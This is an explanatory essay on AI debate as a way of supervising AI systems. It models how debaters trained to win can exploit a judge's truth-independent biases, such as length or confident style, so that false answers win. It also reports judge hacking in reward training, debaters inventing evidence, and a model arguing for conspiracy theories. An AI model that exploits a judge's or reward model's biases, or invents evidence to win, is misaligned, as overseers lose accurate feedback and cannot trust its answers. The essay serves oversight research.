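# How training AI debaters to win can turn a judge's neutral bias into one that favours false answers

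## AI debate, biased judges and what makes a bias independent of the truth

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer alone. Two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the debate and picks a winner. A training algorithm then rewards the winner and adjusts the models accordingly. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that people lack the skill or time to check.

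*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model won, following an instruction such as to reward the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one model's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

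In that version the models choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often give one model the true answer and the other a false one, as Irving and colleagues did in their first test, to see whether the true side wins. A *debater* is any model that earns its reward when the judge accepts the answer it argues for. An *honest debater* argues for the true answer and says only what it believes. A *dishonest debater* argues for a false answer and may use true statements, false ones or both. A model assigned a false answer is lying only if it also believes that the answer is false, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out.

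### Why lying should be the harder job

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who misstates the number of primes below one million. The debater must also state the number below 500,000, which implies a count for the upper half. Since the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too. The opponent points to a false half, the debater has to split it again, and after about twenty rounds the dispute is only about whether one number is prime. A judge who could never have counted the primes only has to add, subtract and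 test that number. Irving and colleagues also prove that for any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (the class called PSPACE), there is a judge that does only quick checks and reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

A judge's biases can affect the result more easily when the debate is in ordinary language. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to weigh each reply, and a confident tone or an extra paragraph could sway the judge each time. Tone could not matter in the prime-counting game, because the judge only did sums. Irving and colleagues hope that convincing a judge will come to mean finding subtle counterarguments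 "rather than misleading salesmanship". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human cognitive biases make it uncertain whether they have one.

The 2018 proposal also had judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Under that rule, an optimal debater never lies if lies are easier to refute than truths. Julian Michael and colleagues dropped the automatic penalty in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), so the judge decides how much a lie counts against a debater.

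### The verdict as a training signal

Each verdict becomes a reward, and training makes whatever won more likely next time. Irving and colleagues say that after training, the model can answer without a debate. The user then sees no opposing case, and the quality of the answer depends on the judge's verdicts during training. Irving and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the debates, because human time is expensive.

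Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdict of a weaker, unchanging model as the reward. When the model had no opponent, its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic to argue against each solution largely stopped this, provided the critic had to keep its speeches short. In a blog post with the same title, the team hypothesises that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents this. *Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by arguing correctly.

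### Random noise and systematic error

Some of a judge's mistakes do little harm to training. Suppose the judge picks the wrong winner in one debate out of ten, regardless of who the debaters are or what they said. A strategy that would have won 80% of its debates now wins 74%, and one that would have won 60% wins 58%. The better strategy still wins more often, so training still favours it, though with a weaker signal.

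Systematic mistakes are different because a debater can learn them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* separates the two cases by comparing the reward overseers actually give, R, with the reward a judge who knew the truth would give, R\*. A model that can predict the difference between them may learn to pursue it, much as a student who is smarter than their teacher might write answers they know are wrong but that earn high marks.

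A judge's systematic errors can be correlated with the truth or independent of it. *Truth-correlated errors* fall more often on one side, either the true or the false one. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs, produces such errors when a popular belief is false, because the dishonest debater starts with an advantage. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to influence this bias but left open whether they would reduce or amplify it. Debate would help if debaters found the bias easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

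A judge has a *truth-independent bias* if it favours some feature of an argument, such as length, equally strongly whether the argument defends the right answer or the wrong one. An experimenter can check for this by adding the feature to each side's argument in turn and seeing whether the verdicts shift by the same amount.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came close to running that check on people. They generated debates about four detective stories with known solutions, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one debater's speeches to make them wordier, add jargon or logical fallacies, or exploit the influence of whatever the judge had read first. In some versions they altered the speeches of the debater accusing the culprit, and in others those of the opponent. Across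 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but its interval (−0.8 to 22.3) includes zero.

The researchers kept only those rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the 8.6-point figure applies to texts already known to work. The wordier speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the 11.1 points can't be attributed to length alone. Finally, the statistical model used a single coefficient for the effect, whichever side had the altered speeches, and so assumed that the effect was equally strong on the true and false sides. That assumption is reasonable, but the study did not establish it.

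Some AI judges prefer longer responses and others prefer shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting such biases, tested models on pairs where the extra length was filler. Three models favoured the longer response, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. A Claude model favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04). All of these models preferred the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. Length bias therefore depends on the particular judge, and anyone planning a debate has to measure it for the judge they use.

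### How an even-handed judge comes to favour the false side

A judge might pick the true answer in 70% of debates when the arguments are equally long, but give the side with the longer argument an extra 10 percentage points' chance of winning. The honest debater would then win 80% of debates when its argument is longer and 60% when the dishonest debater's is.

If each debater gives the longer argument half the time, the judge is right in 70% of debates, just as before. The bias changes many individual verdicts but not the average. If the dishonest debater gives the longer argument in 90% of debates, accuracy is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80, which is 62%. If it always does, accuracy is 60%. The judge's rule is the same in all these cases and does not depend on which answer is true.

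In general, let *a* be the judge's accuracy without the bonus, *d* the size of the bonus, and *q* the share of debates in which the false side is longer. Then

accuracy = (1 − q)(a + d) + q(a − d) = a + d(1 − 2q).

The last term, d(1 − 2*q*), is the average shift for the true side. It is zero when *q* is one half and changes sign there.

| Debates in which the false side is longer | Judge's accuracy |
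|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

The shift is at most *d* in either direction, so a 10-point bias cannot by itself make this judge worse than a coin toss. That would take a bias of more than 20 points or a judge who started out weaker.

Researchers who compare accuracy in two groups of cases measure *2d*. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of AI judges that compare answers about images, defines length bias as accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one minus accuracy when it is the shorter one. For the judge in the example, this is 80 minus 60, or 20 points.

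The arithmetic assumes a fixed bonus of 10 points, which cannot apply to a judge who is already right 95% of the time, and it ignores how much longer one argument is than the other. Its larger simplification is to treat *q* as fixed. This is reasonable for some features, such as speaking order. Liu and colleagues found that their judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second, which would correspond to a *d* of about 11 points. (Some of this difference may come from the stories themselves, since there were only four and each had a fixed order.) If the protocol draws the speaking order by lot, *q* stays at one half throughout training and debaters cannot exploit the bias. But debaters choose how long their arguments are, so training can change *q* for length.

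### Ordinary arguments and the arguments that training produces

Measurements of a judge's bias usually come from ordinary text, which nobody wrote to win over that judge. Once debaters have trained to win, the judge sees a different set of arguments, called the *induced distribution*, and both *q* and *d* can change. The dishonest debater may learn to give the longer argument more often, which raises *q*, and it may learn which kinds of length sway the judge most, which raises *d*.

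A change in *q* can greatly reduce a judge's accuracy even if *d* stays the same. The feature in the image study was informativeness, or how much information an answer gives, and it favoured the wrong answer in 32% of the original test cases. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on those cases. When the researchers removed cases until informativeness favoured the wrong answer in half of those that remained, the same judges did only slightly better than guessing. A fall of some 15 points as *q* goes from 0.32 to 0.5 implies a *d* of around 40 points. Most of the judges' apparent skill on the original data therefore came from relying on informativeness.

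In an early case from the 2018 paper, debate changed the arguments the judge saw. The judge was a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, each player first committed to a digit, then the two took turns revealing real pixels of the image, using a search with full access to the judge to choose their moves. The judge then only had to choose between the two claimed digits, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time, so debate helped overall. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. The judge's record on random pixels would not have predicted the errors on 8s. Irving and colleagues suspect the clustering arose because the rules let players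 reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research: optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketch an argument that a debate-trained system is safe. It assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries", which good judgment on everyday questions does not guarantee. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, has also proposed a protocol that tolerates a bounded share of judge errors.

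How training changes *q* depends on how the debaters respond to the bias. In the example, going from the shorter argument to the longer one raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 points, whether it is honest or dishonest, so both have the same reason to write more. If both do so to the same extent, neither ends up longer and the judge is back at 70%, which is the equilibrium that a defender of debate would hope for. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides matched in strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they proposed running both from the same trained model. That equalises their skill, but the honest debater must still defend a true answer with statements it believes, while the dishonest one is under no such restriction. The *exploitation gap* is the difference between what the dishonest and the honest debater gain from the same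 bias when each does its best. The effect of training on *q* depends on the sign of this gap, which is positive if the dishonest debater ends up with more of the favoured feature once both are trying to win.

The honest debater could have the advantage, since a true answer may come with more evidence to cite and fewer contradictions to explain away. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, Julian Michael described a study in which judges got better at finding the truth as the debaters got better at winning. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* found mixed signs on subjective questions, which have no right answer to score the judge against. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality, including clarity, in direct comparisons. A judge biased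 towards clear prose might well have sided with the insincere debater on those questions.

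## When both sides' use of a bias cancels out and when it does not

A simple model of the debate shows when the exploitation gap favours the dishonest debater. The model is an illustration with invented numbers. It is not a published result, but economists have built closely related models to study trials.

### A contest in which style has a price

Let *style* be any feature, such as length, that the judge likes but carries no information about which answer is true. The honest debater uses an amount sH ≥ 0 of it, and the dishonest debater uses an amount sD ≥ 0. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the true answer.

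A fixed bonus in percentage points breaks down near certainty, so the model measures the bias in log-odds instead. The log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0 means 50%, 1 means about 73% and 3 means about 95%. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a judge from 50% to 73%, but takes a judge at 95% only to 98%. The model adds up all influences on this scale:

log-odds that the judge picks the true answer = t + b(sH − sD)

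Here t is the true side's advantage when neither debater uses style, for instance because its evidence is better. The bias b is the amount that one unit of style adds to the side of the debater who uses it, and it is the same for both debaters.

Without a limit on style, both debaters would keep adding it, so the model gives a debater a penalty of c·s²/2 for using s units. The first bit of style adds almost no penalty, and each further bit adds more. The penalty represents whatever limits a debater in practice, such as being marked down in training or the risk that the opponent exposes a padded claim. The coefficient c is cH for the honest debater and cD for the dishonest one, and the two might differ because a debater restricted to true statements may run out of things to add sooner.

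Each debater earns 1 for a win and nothing for a loss. The honest debater therefore picks sH to maximise p − cH·sH²/2, and the dishonest debater picks sD to maximise (1 − p) − cD·sD²/2. A little more style adds b times that amount to the log-odds, and a small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. The gain from one more small unit of style is therefore b·p(1 − p), and its cost is c·s. A debater does best at the point where the two are equal:

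sH = b·p(1 − p)/cH and sD = b·p(1 − p)/cD

The numerators are the same because whatever probability one debater gains, the other loses. Only the costs can make the two amounts differ. Putting both into the first equation gives the judge's accuracy at equilibrium:

log-odds = t − b²·p(1 − p)·(1/cD − 1/cH)

The last term is the exploitation gap on the log-odds scale. It is zero when the two debaters' style costs are equal, and it favours the false answer when the dishonest debater's are lower. Since p appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trying values. The solution is each debater's best choice as long as that debater's cost rate is above roughly 0.1·b², which is true of every example here.

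### Equal and unequal costs

When t = 1 and b = 1, the judge picks the true answer 73% of the time if neither debater uses style. If style is penalised at a rate of 0.5 for both debaters, each uses 0.39 units. At a rate of 0.125, each uses 1.57 units, four times as much. Accuracy stays at 73% in both cases. The bias cancels at any strength, although both debaters incur a penalty for style that gives neither an advantage.

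If the honest debater's cost rate is 0.5 and the dishonest debater's is 0.125, then 1/cD − 1/cH is 8 − 2 = 6, and the log-odds must equal 1 − 6p(1 − p). This holds at about p = 0.394, where p(1 − p) is 0.239 and the log-odds are about −0.43, which corresponds to 39.4%. The true side's probability therefore falls from 73% to about 39%, so a judge who leaned towards the truth now does worse than chance.

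| Honest debater's cost rate | Dishonest debater's cost rate | Honest debater's style | Dishonest debater's style | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 73% |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.48 | 1.91 | 39% |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 85% |

The third row marks the threshold at which the judge does no better than chance. In general, this happens when 1/cD − 1/cH reaches 4t/b², which with these numbers means the dishonest debater's style costs a third as much as the honest debater's. If the judge has better evidence (a larger t), the costs must differ more to reach this threshold.

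The effect depends on the size of the costs as well as their ratio. If style costs both debaters ten times as much, at 5 and 1.25, the dishonest debater still has a fourfold advantage, but neither uses much style and accuracy only drops to 71%. The strength of the bias, b, enters as a square, because a stronger bias makes each unit of style more effective and also gives both debaters a reason to use more of it. Halving b to 0.5, at the original unequal costs, shrinks the shift in log-odds from 1.43 to 0.34 and leaves the judge at 66% accuracy.

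When the honest debater can add style more easily, as in the last row, the same bias helps the truth. The honest debater uses four times as much style as its opponent, and the judge's accuracy rises from 73% to 85%. This gain of 12 points is much smaller than the 34-point loss in the opposite case, partly because accuracy that starts at 73% has less room to rise than to fall. The debaters' incentives also differ, because the benefit of extra style is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the debate is close. As the honest debater pulls ahead, both have less reason to add style, but when the dishonest debater catches up, the debate gets closer and both add more.

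### What a cap does

Capping style at 0.3 units for both sides restores the judge's accuracy to 73% in the unequal case. At that accuracy, more style gains either debater about 0.20 per unit. This is more than either gives up for it at 0.3 units, which is 0.15 per unit for the honest debater and 0.04 for the dishonest one. Both therefore use style up to the cap, and because they use equal amounts, the bias cancels.

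Whoever sets the cap does not need to know which debater is dishonest, but does need some idea of how much style an honest debater would use. In this example, any cap up to 0.39 closes the gap in style completely. With a cap of 1, the honest debater stops at 0.47 because using more would hurt it more than help, while the dishonest debater goes to 1, and accuracy is 62%. A loose cap restrains only the dishonest debater, so it narrows the gap without closing it.

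The cap also has to apply to the feature that the judge responds to. A word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues gave their critic controls length but not tone, and a debater who can no longer add words might put more effort into sounding confident. If the judge likes both features, the model has a separate b and pair of costs for each, and a cap on length removes only the gap in length.

### When equal use still does harm

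So far t has been constant, but a speech has limited room, so padding can push out evidence. Suppose both debaters replace half of their evidence with equal amounts of padding, and that this reduces the true side's advantage from 1 to 0.5. The padding cancels out, but accuracy still falls from 73% to 62% because the judge has less evidence to go on.

Whether debaters would replace evidence with padding depends on how much each is worth to them. Suppose a full speech of evidence is worth 2 to the honest debater and 1 to the dishonest one, so that t is 1, and a full speech of padding is worth 3 to either. Each debater then gains by replacing evidence with padding, whatever the other does. If padding is limited to half of each speech, the remaining evidence is worth 1 to the honest debater and 0.5 to the dishonest one, which gives the 62% above. With no limit, both speeches are all padding,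 and the judge has a 50% chance of choosing the honest debater. The honest debater, at least, would have preferred an agreement not to pad.

Now suppose a speech of padding is worth 1.5. The honest debater would lose by replacing its evidence with padding, because its evidence is worth more than that, but the dishonest debater would gain, because its evidence is worth less. The dishonest debater therefore gives a speech of pure padding, the log-odds of a correct verdict fall from 1 to 0.5, and accuracy is again 62%. A debater who uses style in place of evidence gives up that evidence, and the side with the better evidence gives up more.

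So checking that the two sides' speeches are equally long or equally confident is not enough to test a debate protocol. Matching style shows that the exploitation gap is small, but only the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers can show how much evidence the judge lost.

A tight word limit stops padding, but it also lowers t directly if it leaves too little room for the evidence. In such a model, the best limit is short enough to discourage padding but long enough to fit the argument.

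### Trials as contests of effort

Economists call a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of a prize a contest, and several have modelled lawsuits this way. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, come closest to the model above. In their version a plaintiff and a defendant each spend money to produce evidence, and a court updates its opinion by Bayes' rule, taking the evidence at face value without asking how each side got it. Three things then determine the verdict: the truth, the court's bias and the amounts spent. In one form of their model the odds of a guilty verdict are

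(odds the court starts with) × (odds contributed by the truth) × (plaintiff's spending effect ÷ defendant's spending effect)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the same form as t + b(sH − sD). The court's starting odds and the truth together correspond to t, and the logarithms of the two spending effects correspond to style.

Suppose a defendant is guilty, the court starts out neutral, and the truth contributes odds of 7 to 3 in favour of guilt. If both sides spend the same, the court finds the defendant guilty 70% of the time. If the defendant's spending has four times the effect, this falls to 37%. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the side with the truth gets stronger evidence for equal spending, which they call natural but not universal. For example, plaintiffs made ill by asbestos may still struggle to prove the cause. They also take each side's spending as given, and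 remark that the bigger spender need not be the one telling the truth. Their model therefore shows how a difference in effort can mislead a court, but not which side will make more effort. The cost terms in the illustration above are one way to explain that.

In Hirshleifer and Osborne's *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), both sides choose their effort. They define justice as the plaintiff's relative success matching the defendant's degree of fault. They conclude that achieving it depends on how decisive effort is compared with true fault, which here is the size of b relative to t.

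Skaperdas and Vaidya also show that the outcome depends heavily on the judge's randomness. The formula above fits a court that finds guilt with a probability equal to its degree of belief. If the court instead convicts whenever its belief passes a threshold, and both parties know its starting opinion, the party that gets the court's belief onto its side of the threshold always wins. In the illustration, with t = 1, b = 1 and the unequal costs, the honest debater would never use more than 2 units of style, because at that point the cost equals the value of winning. The dishonest debater can go just above 3 units, which overcomes both the honest side's style and its advantage of 1, and win for certain at a cost of about 0.56. The first model's smooth curve is therefore the more favourable assumption for the honest debater. A debater that has learned exactly how a particular AI judge decides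 may be closer to the threshold model.

### Juries with a favourite

Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996) models a jury that begins the trial with a bias and naively treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side has picked what suits it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, "as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence".

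*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a trial using coin flips. The truth is the coin's long-run share of heads, which both sides know. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails favour the defendant. Each side pays a constant price per flip and shows the jury only the flips that help its case. The jury's prior opinion works like a handful of imaginary flips it has already seen, and its estimate is the share of heads among those flips and the ones it is shown.

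A worked case shows why the prior drops out. Let the true share be 70%, let each flip cost 1, and let the defendant pay the plaintiff 100 times the jury's estimate. To get one head the plaintiff needs 1/0.7 flips on average, so a head costs about 1.43. A tail costs the defendant 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Write H and T for the total heads and tails in the jury's collection, the imaginary ones included. One more head raises the estimate H/(H + T) by about T/(H + T)², and one more tail lowers it by about H/(H + T)². Each side keeps flipping until 100 times that change equals the price. Dividing one condition by the other gives

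H/T = (price of a tail)/(price of a head) = 0.7/0.3

The jury's estimate is then 70%, which is the truth, and the condition does not depend on the prior. In this example, the two sides stop when the collection holds 14.7 heads and 6.3 tails. If the jury began with one imaginary head and four imaginary tails, the plaintiff supplies the other 13.7 heads and the defendant supplies the other 2.3 tails. The side favoured by the prior therefore supplies less evidence, and its opponent supplies more.

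The result fails if the jury's prior is too strong. Suppose the jury starts with ten imaginary tails and one head. That is more than the 6.3 tails the defendant would want, so the defendant produces nothing. The plaintiff cannot profitably close the gap, and the estimate ends at 62%. Froeb and Kobayashi's result therefore requires both litigants to produce evidence.

The more important assumption for debate is that both parties flip the same coin and neither can report a head as a tail. Since the coin favours the plaintiff, the plaintiff needs fewer flips for each piece of favourable evidence, and this difference leads the jury to the truth. A defendant who could report every flip as tails would need only 1 flip per tail, instead of an average of 3.33, while the plaintiff would still need 1.43 per head. The same condition then gives an estimate of 1/(1 + 1.43), or 41%, even though the jury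 is no more naive than before and the rules are otherwise the same. Competition in this model corrects the jury's leaning because the truth determines how many flips each side needs, and it stops doing so when a debater can make things up.

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, accept that the jury's bias disappears completely when both sides produce evidence, but they also let plaintiffs decide whether to sue and defendants decide whether to fight. In their model, strong jury opinions worsen the quality of the cases that parties file and defend. This problem has no direct counterpart when an experimenter assigns two AI models to opposite answers, though it could arise if a debater were allowed to concede.

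Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino also replace the imaginary flips added to the collection with a bias that multiplies, and let the jury's perception of arguments depend on scale. Under these conditions the bias generally survives the competition and, according to Botelho, can even grow. To see why in a simplified version, suppose the jury counts every tail as two. The gains from another head and another tail both change, but their ratio does not, so the parties still produce heads and tails in the proportion 7 to 3. The jury reads this as 7 to 6 and arrives at 54%. More evidence can make up for a head start, but here the jury overcounts each extra tail as much as the one before. Farmer and Pecorino also find that making the loser pay the winner's costs, known as the English rule, may worsen the effects of a strong bias.

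The two papers agree about costs but differ about how the bias enters. In both, the jury favours a party, so neither describes a judge who likes long or fluent arguments whoever makes them. A preference for style is also a multiplier, since each unit of style counts as b units, but it applies to both sides, so it favours one party only if that party can produce style more easily. Botelho drops the assumption that the court follows a fixed rule. In her game the court can appoint its own expert, rely on one party or both, or ignore them all, and what litigants report depends on what they expect the court to do. Prior beliefs still affect the result in that game.

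### Advocates who stretch the same evidence

A later paper, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), *Adversarial Decision-Making*, shows that bias can appear even when neither side has better evidence or can argue its case more easily. In its model, the court and both parties see all the evidence, and the parties compete by proposing interpretations of it. The plaintiff proposes a high level of damages, the defendant a low one, and the court picks whichever interpretation makes the evidence more likely. If the court can rank the two perfectly, both parties propose the same, best-supported interpretation, because a party that stretched the evidence further than its rival would lose.

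A noisy court, however, sometimes picks the less likely interpretation, so each party can move away from the best one, accepting a lower chance of winning in exchange for a better payment if it wins. If the evidence penalises exaggeration more in one direction than in the other, the two parties exaggerate by different amounts. The average decision is then biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at distinguishing the two interpretations or as the amount of evidence grows.

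Here both sides are equally informed, and exaggerating is penalised only by a loss of credibility. The result depends instead on the prize growing with the size of the claim. In a debate between two fixed answers, a debater rewarded only for winning gets the same reward for a win however extreme its speech, so it lacks this reason to exaggerate. It would have that reason if its reward grew with the size of the claim the judge accepted.

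Economists have also asked whether a court would do better without advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the most favourable evidence each party produces with one that relies on an investigator who averages a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator is neutral, and neither court is better in every case.

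### Free words and unequal knowledge

In the models so far, effort or evidence usually takes resources. The remaining two models assume that messages take none, which economists call cheap talk. This is a fair description of much of what debaters do, because a language model needs almost no resources to produce words.

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert, who knows the true state of the world, and a quack, who knows nothing about it. The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Both speakers name a number at the same time, and each cares only about being chosen. The judge has a private signal of the state that is off by no more than a known amount, so any claim further from the signal than that must be false. If only one claim could be true, the judge knows who the expert is. If both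 could be true, the two speakers look equally good.

If the judge broke ties at random, the quack would do best by naming moderate numbers, which are less likely to fail the test. In the best equilibrium for the judge, ties go more often to the speaker with the more extreme claim. This bias makes up for the greater risk of extreme claims, so the quack has no reason to prefer moderate ones and the expert does best by telling the truth. A bias that ignores who is speaking therefore supports honesty here. When the judge's signal can be off by up to 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time, according to the paper's formulas. Hörner and Onuchic also prove that a more elaborate exchange between the speakers could not help this judge.

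Neither speaker is penalised for making extreme claims, but they differ in what they know. The expert's claim always passes the judge's test, while the quack's passes only by luck. A dishonest debater, unlike the quack, may know the truth. Suppose the true state is 0.5, the expert says 0.5 and the dishonest debater says 0.55. With the same signal and one of the tie-breaking rules that Hörner and Onuchic construct, the false claim passes the test 95% of the time and then wins the tie 65% of the time, so the liar wins about 62% of these contests. A judge who expected informed liars would have to use a different rule. Hörner and Onuchic's main application compares two chatbots, and they state explicitly that neither is trying to deceive. One chatbot has access to the information and the other does not.

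The same game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which both speakers talk without regard to the state and the judge picks one at random. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) bases a general warning about debate on this kind of equilibrium. In its model, two debaters defend opposite answers and, whatever messages they send, their rewards depend only on the verdict. Given what the judge already has to go on, any particular message therefore earns a debater the same reward whether its answer is true or false. This allows an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth. A perfectly rational judge learns nothing from those messages and does exactly as well as with no debate.

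Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case. They assume the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and they say their result is compatible with experiments in which debate helped. The proposition shows only that rewarding debaters for winning is not enough by itself to make debate informative. The argument also requires that a message's payoff be unrelated to its truth. This condition fails when the judge has private information that true claims tend to match, as in Hörner and Onuchic's model, although the babbling equilibrium remains possible even there.

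A judge who isn't perfectly rational can do worse with debate than without it, and Chen and colleagues cite their own experiments as an example. They asked language models to find mistakes in other models' answers, and scored them with a measure that puts more weight on catching errors than on avoiding false alarms. In four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model of the pair working alone. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues interpret this as consistent with debaters reaching a bad equilibrium, but the experiment can't establish that, because prompts told the debaters to compete and no training took place that could have led them to an equilibrium. A weak judge may also account for part of the loss, since one of the pair could serve as the judge and the baseline was the better of the two.

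## Does freedom from the truth give a debater more ways to persuade?

In the contest model, a judge's even-handed preference for style hurt the true answer only when the dishonest debater could produce style more easily than the honest one. People usually expect the dishonest debater to have this advantage because one who may lie has more arguments to choose from.

### The argument from a larger set of options

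By definition, an honest debater can say only what it believes, while a dishonest one can say anything. The extra options can't hurt a debater that chooses well, because it can ignore them. So whatever the judge likes, the dishonest debater can supply at least as much of it as the honest one.

Let *A* be the set of all speeches, and *B* the set of speeches containing only statements the debater believes. Let *f*(*m*) be how well speech *m* persuades the judge. Every speech in *B* is also in *A*, so the best speech in *A* scores at least as high as the best in *B*.

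This proves the conclusion only if *f* is the same for both debaters, and it isn't, because they defend different answers. Suppose they disagree about whether a museum bought a painting in 1962 or in 1971, and the archive holds a receipt dated 1962. The dishonest debater can quote the receipt, but that would help its opponent. We therefore need *f*(*m*) to measure how far a speech moves the judge towards the false answer, and a separate *g*(*m*) to measure how far it moves the judge towards the true one. The argument shows that the highest *f* in *A* is at least as high as the highest *f* in *B*. Which debater has the advantage depends on how the highest *f* in *A* compares with the highest *g* in *B*, and we can't work that out from the sizes of the two sets.

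A hypothetical example shows that the freedom to lie may or may not put a debater ahead. Suppose that, on the log-odds scale, the receipt is worth 3 to the honest debater and a letter in the same archive is worth 1, for a total of 4. The dishonest debater has one helpful truth, that the painter first became famous in 1970, worth 0.5. It can also invent a second receipt, which adds 3 if the judge believes it and subtracts 2 if the opponent exposes it. If the opponent exposes it one time in five, the invention adds 2 on average and brings the dishonest debater to 2.5, which is a large gain but still less than 4. If the archive held only the letter, the honest debater would have 1 and the dishonest debater would lead.

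The argument also applies to some kinds of style more than others. Both debaters can write smooth sentences, since these need no extra facts. But speaking longer without repetition takes more supporting points, and sounding sure about mixed evidence takes overstatement. A debater limited to what it believes may not be able to do either.

Being allowed to lie can also make a debater less persuasive. If the judge knew that one debater could not lie, it could believe whatever that debater said, and permission to lie would remove this advantage. But in a debate the judge doesn't know which side is honest, so it has to discount what both say because either could be lying.

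One part of the argument survives these objections. If the answer stays fixed, and the judge and opponent behave as before, a debater defending a false answer does at least as well with permission to lie as without it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) gives evidence of how much that permission is worth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue either for the theory or against it. When the researchers also told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The instruction may have made the model less willing to promote them at all, as well as removing its false statements. (One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.)

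A model that misled people was not inherently less persuasive than one that informed them. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for one. The model faced no opponent in these conversations who could argue back and expose its lies.

### What "honest" can mean

How much an honest debater gives up depends on what "honest" means. In many experiments, it means only that the researchers assigned the debater the true answer. Such a debater may say anything its opponent may, so the argument that a dishonest debater has more options does not apply. The honest debater need not believe its answer either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that an opponent who sincerely believes a wrong answer could argue for it just as effectively.

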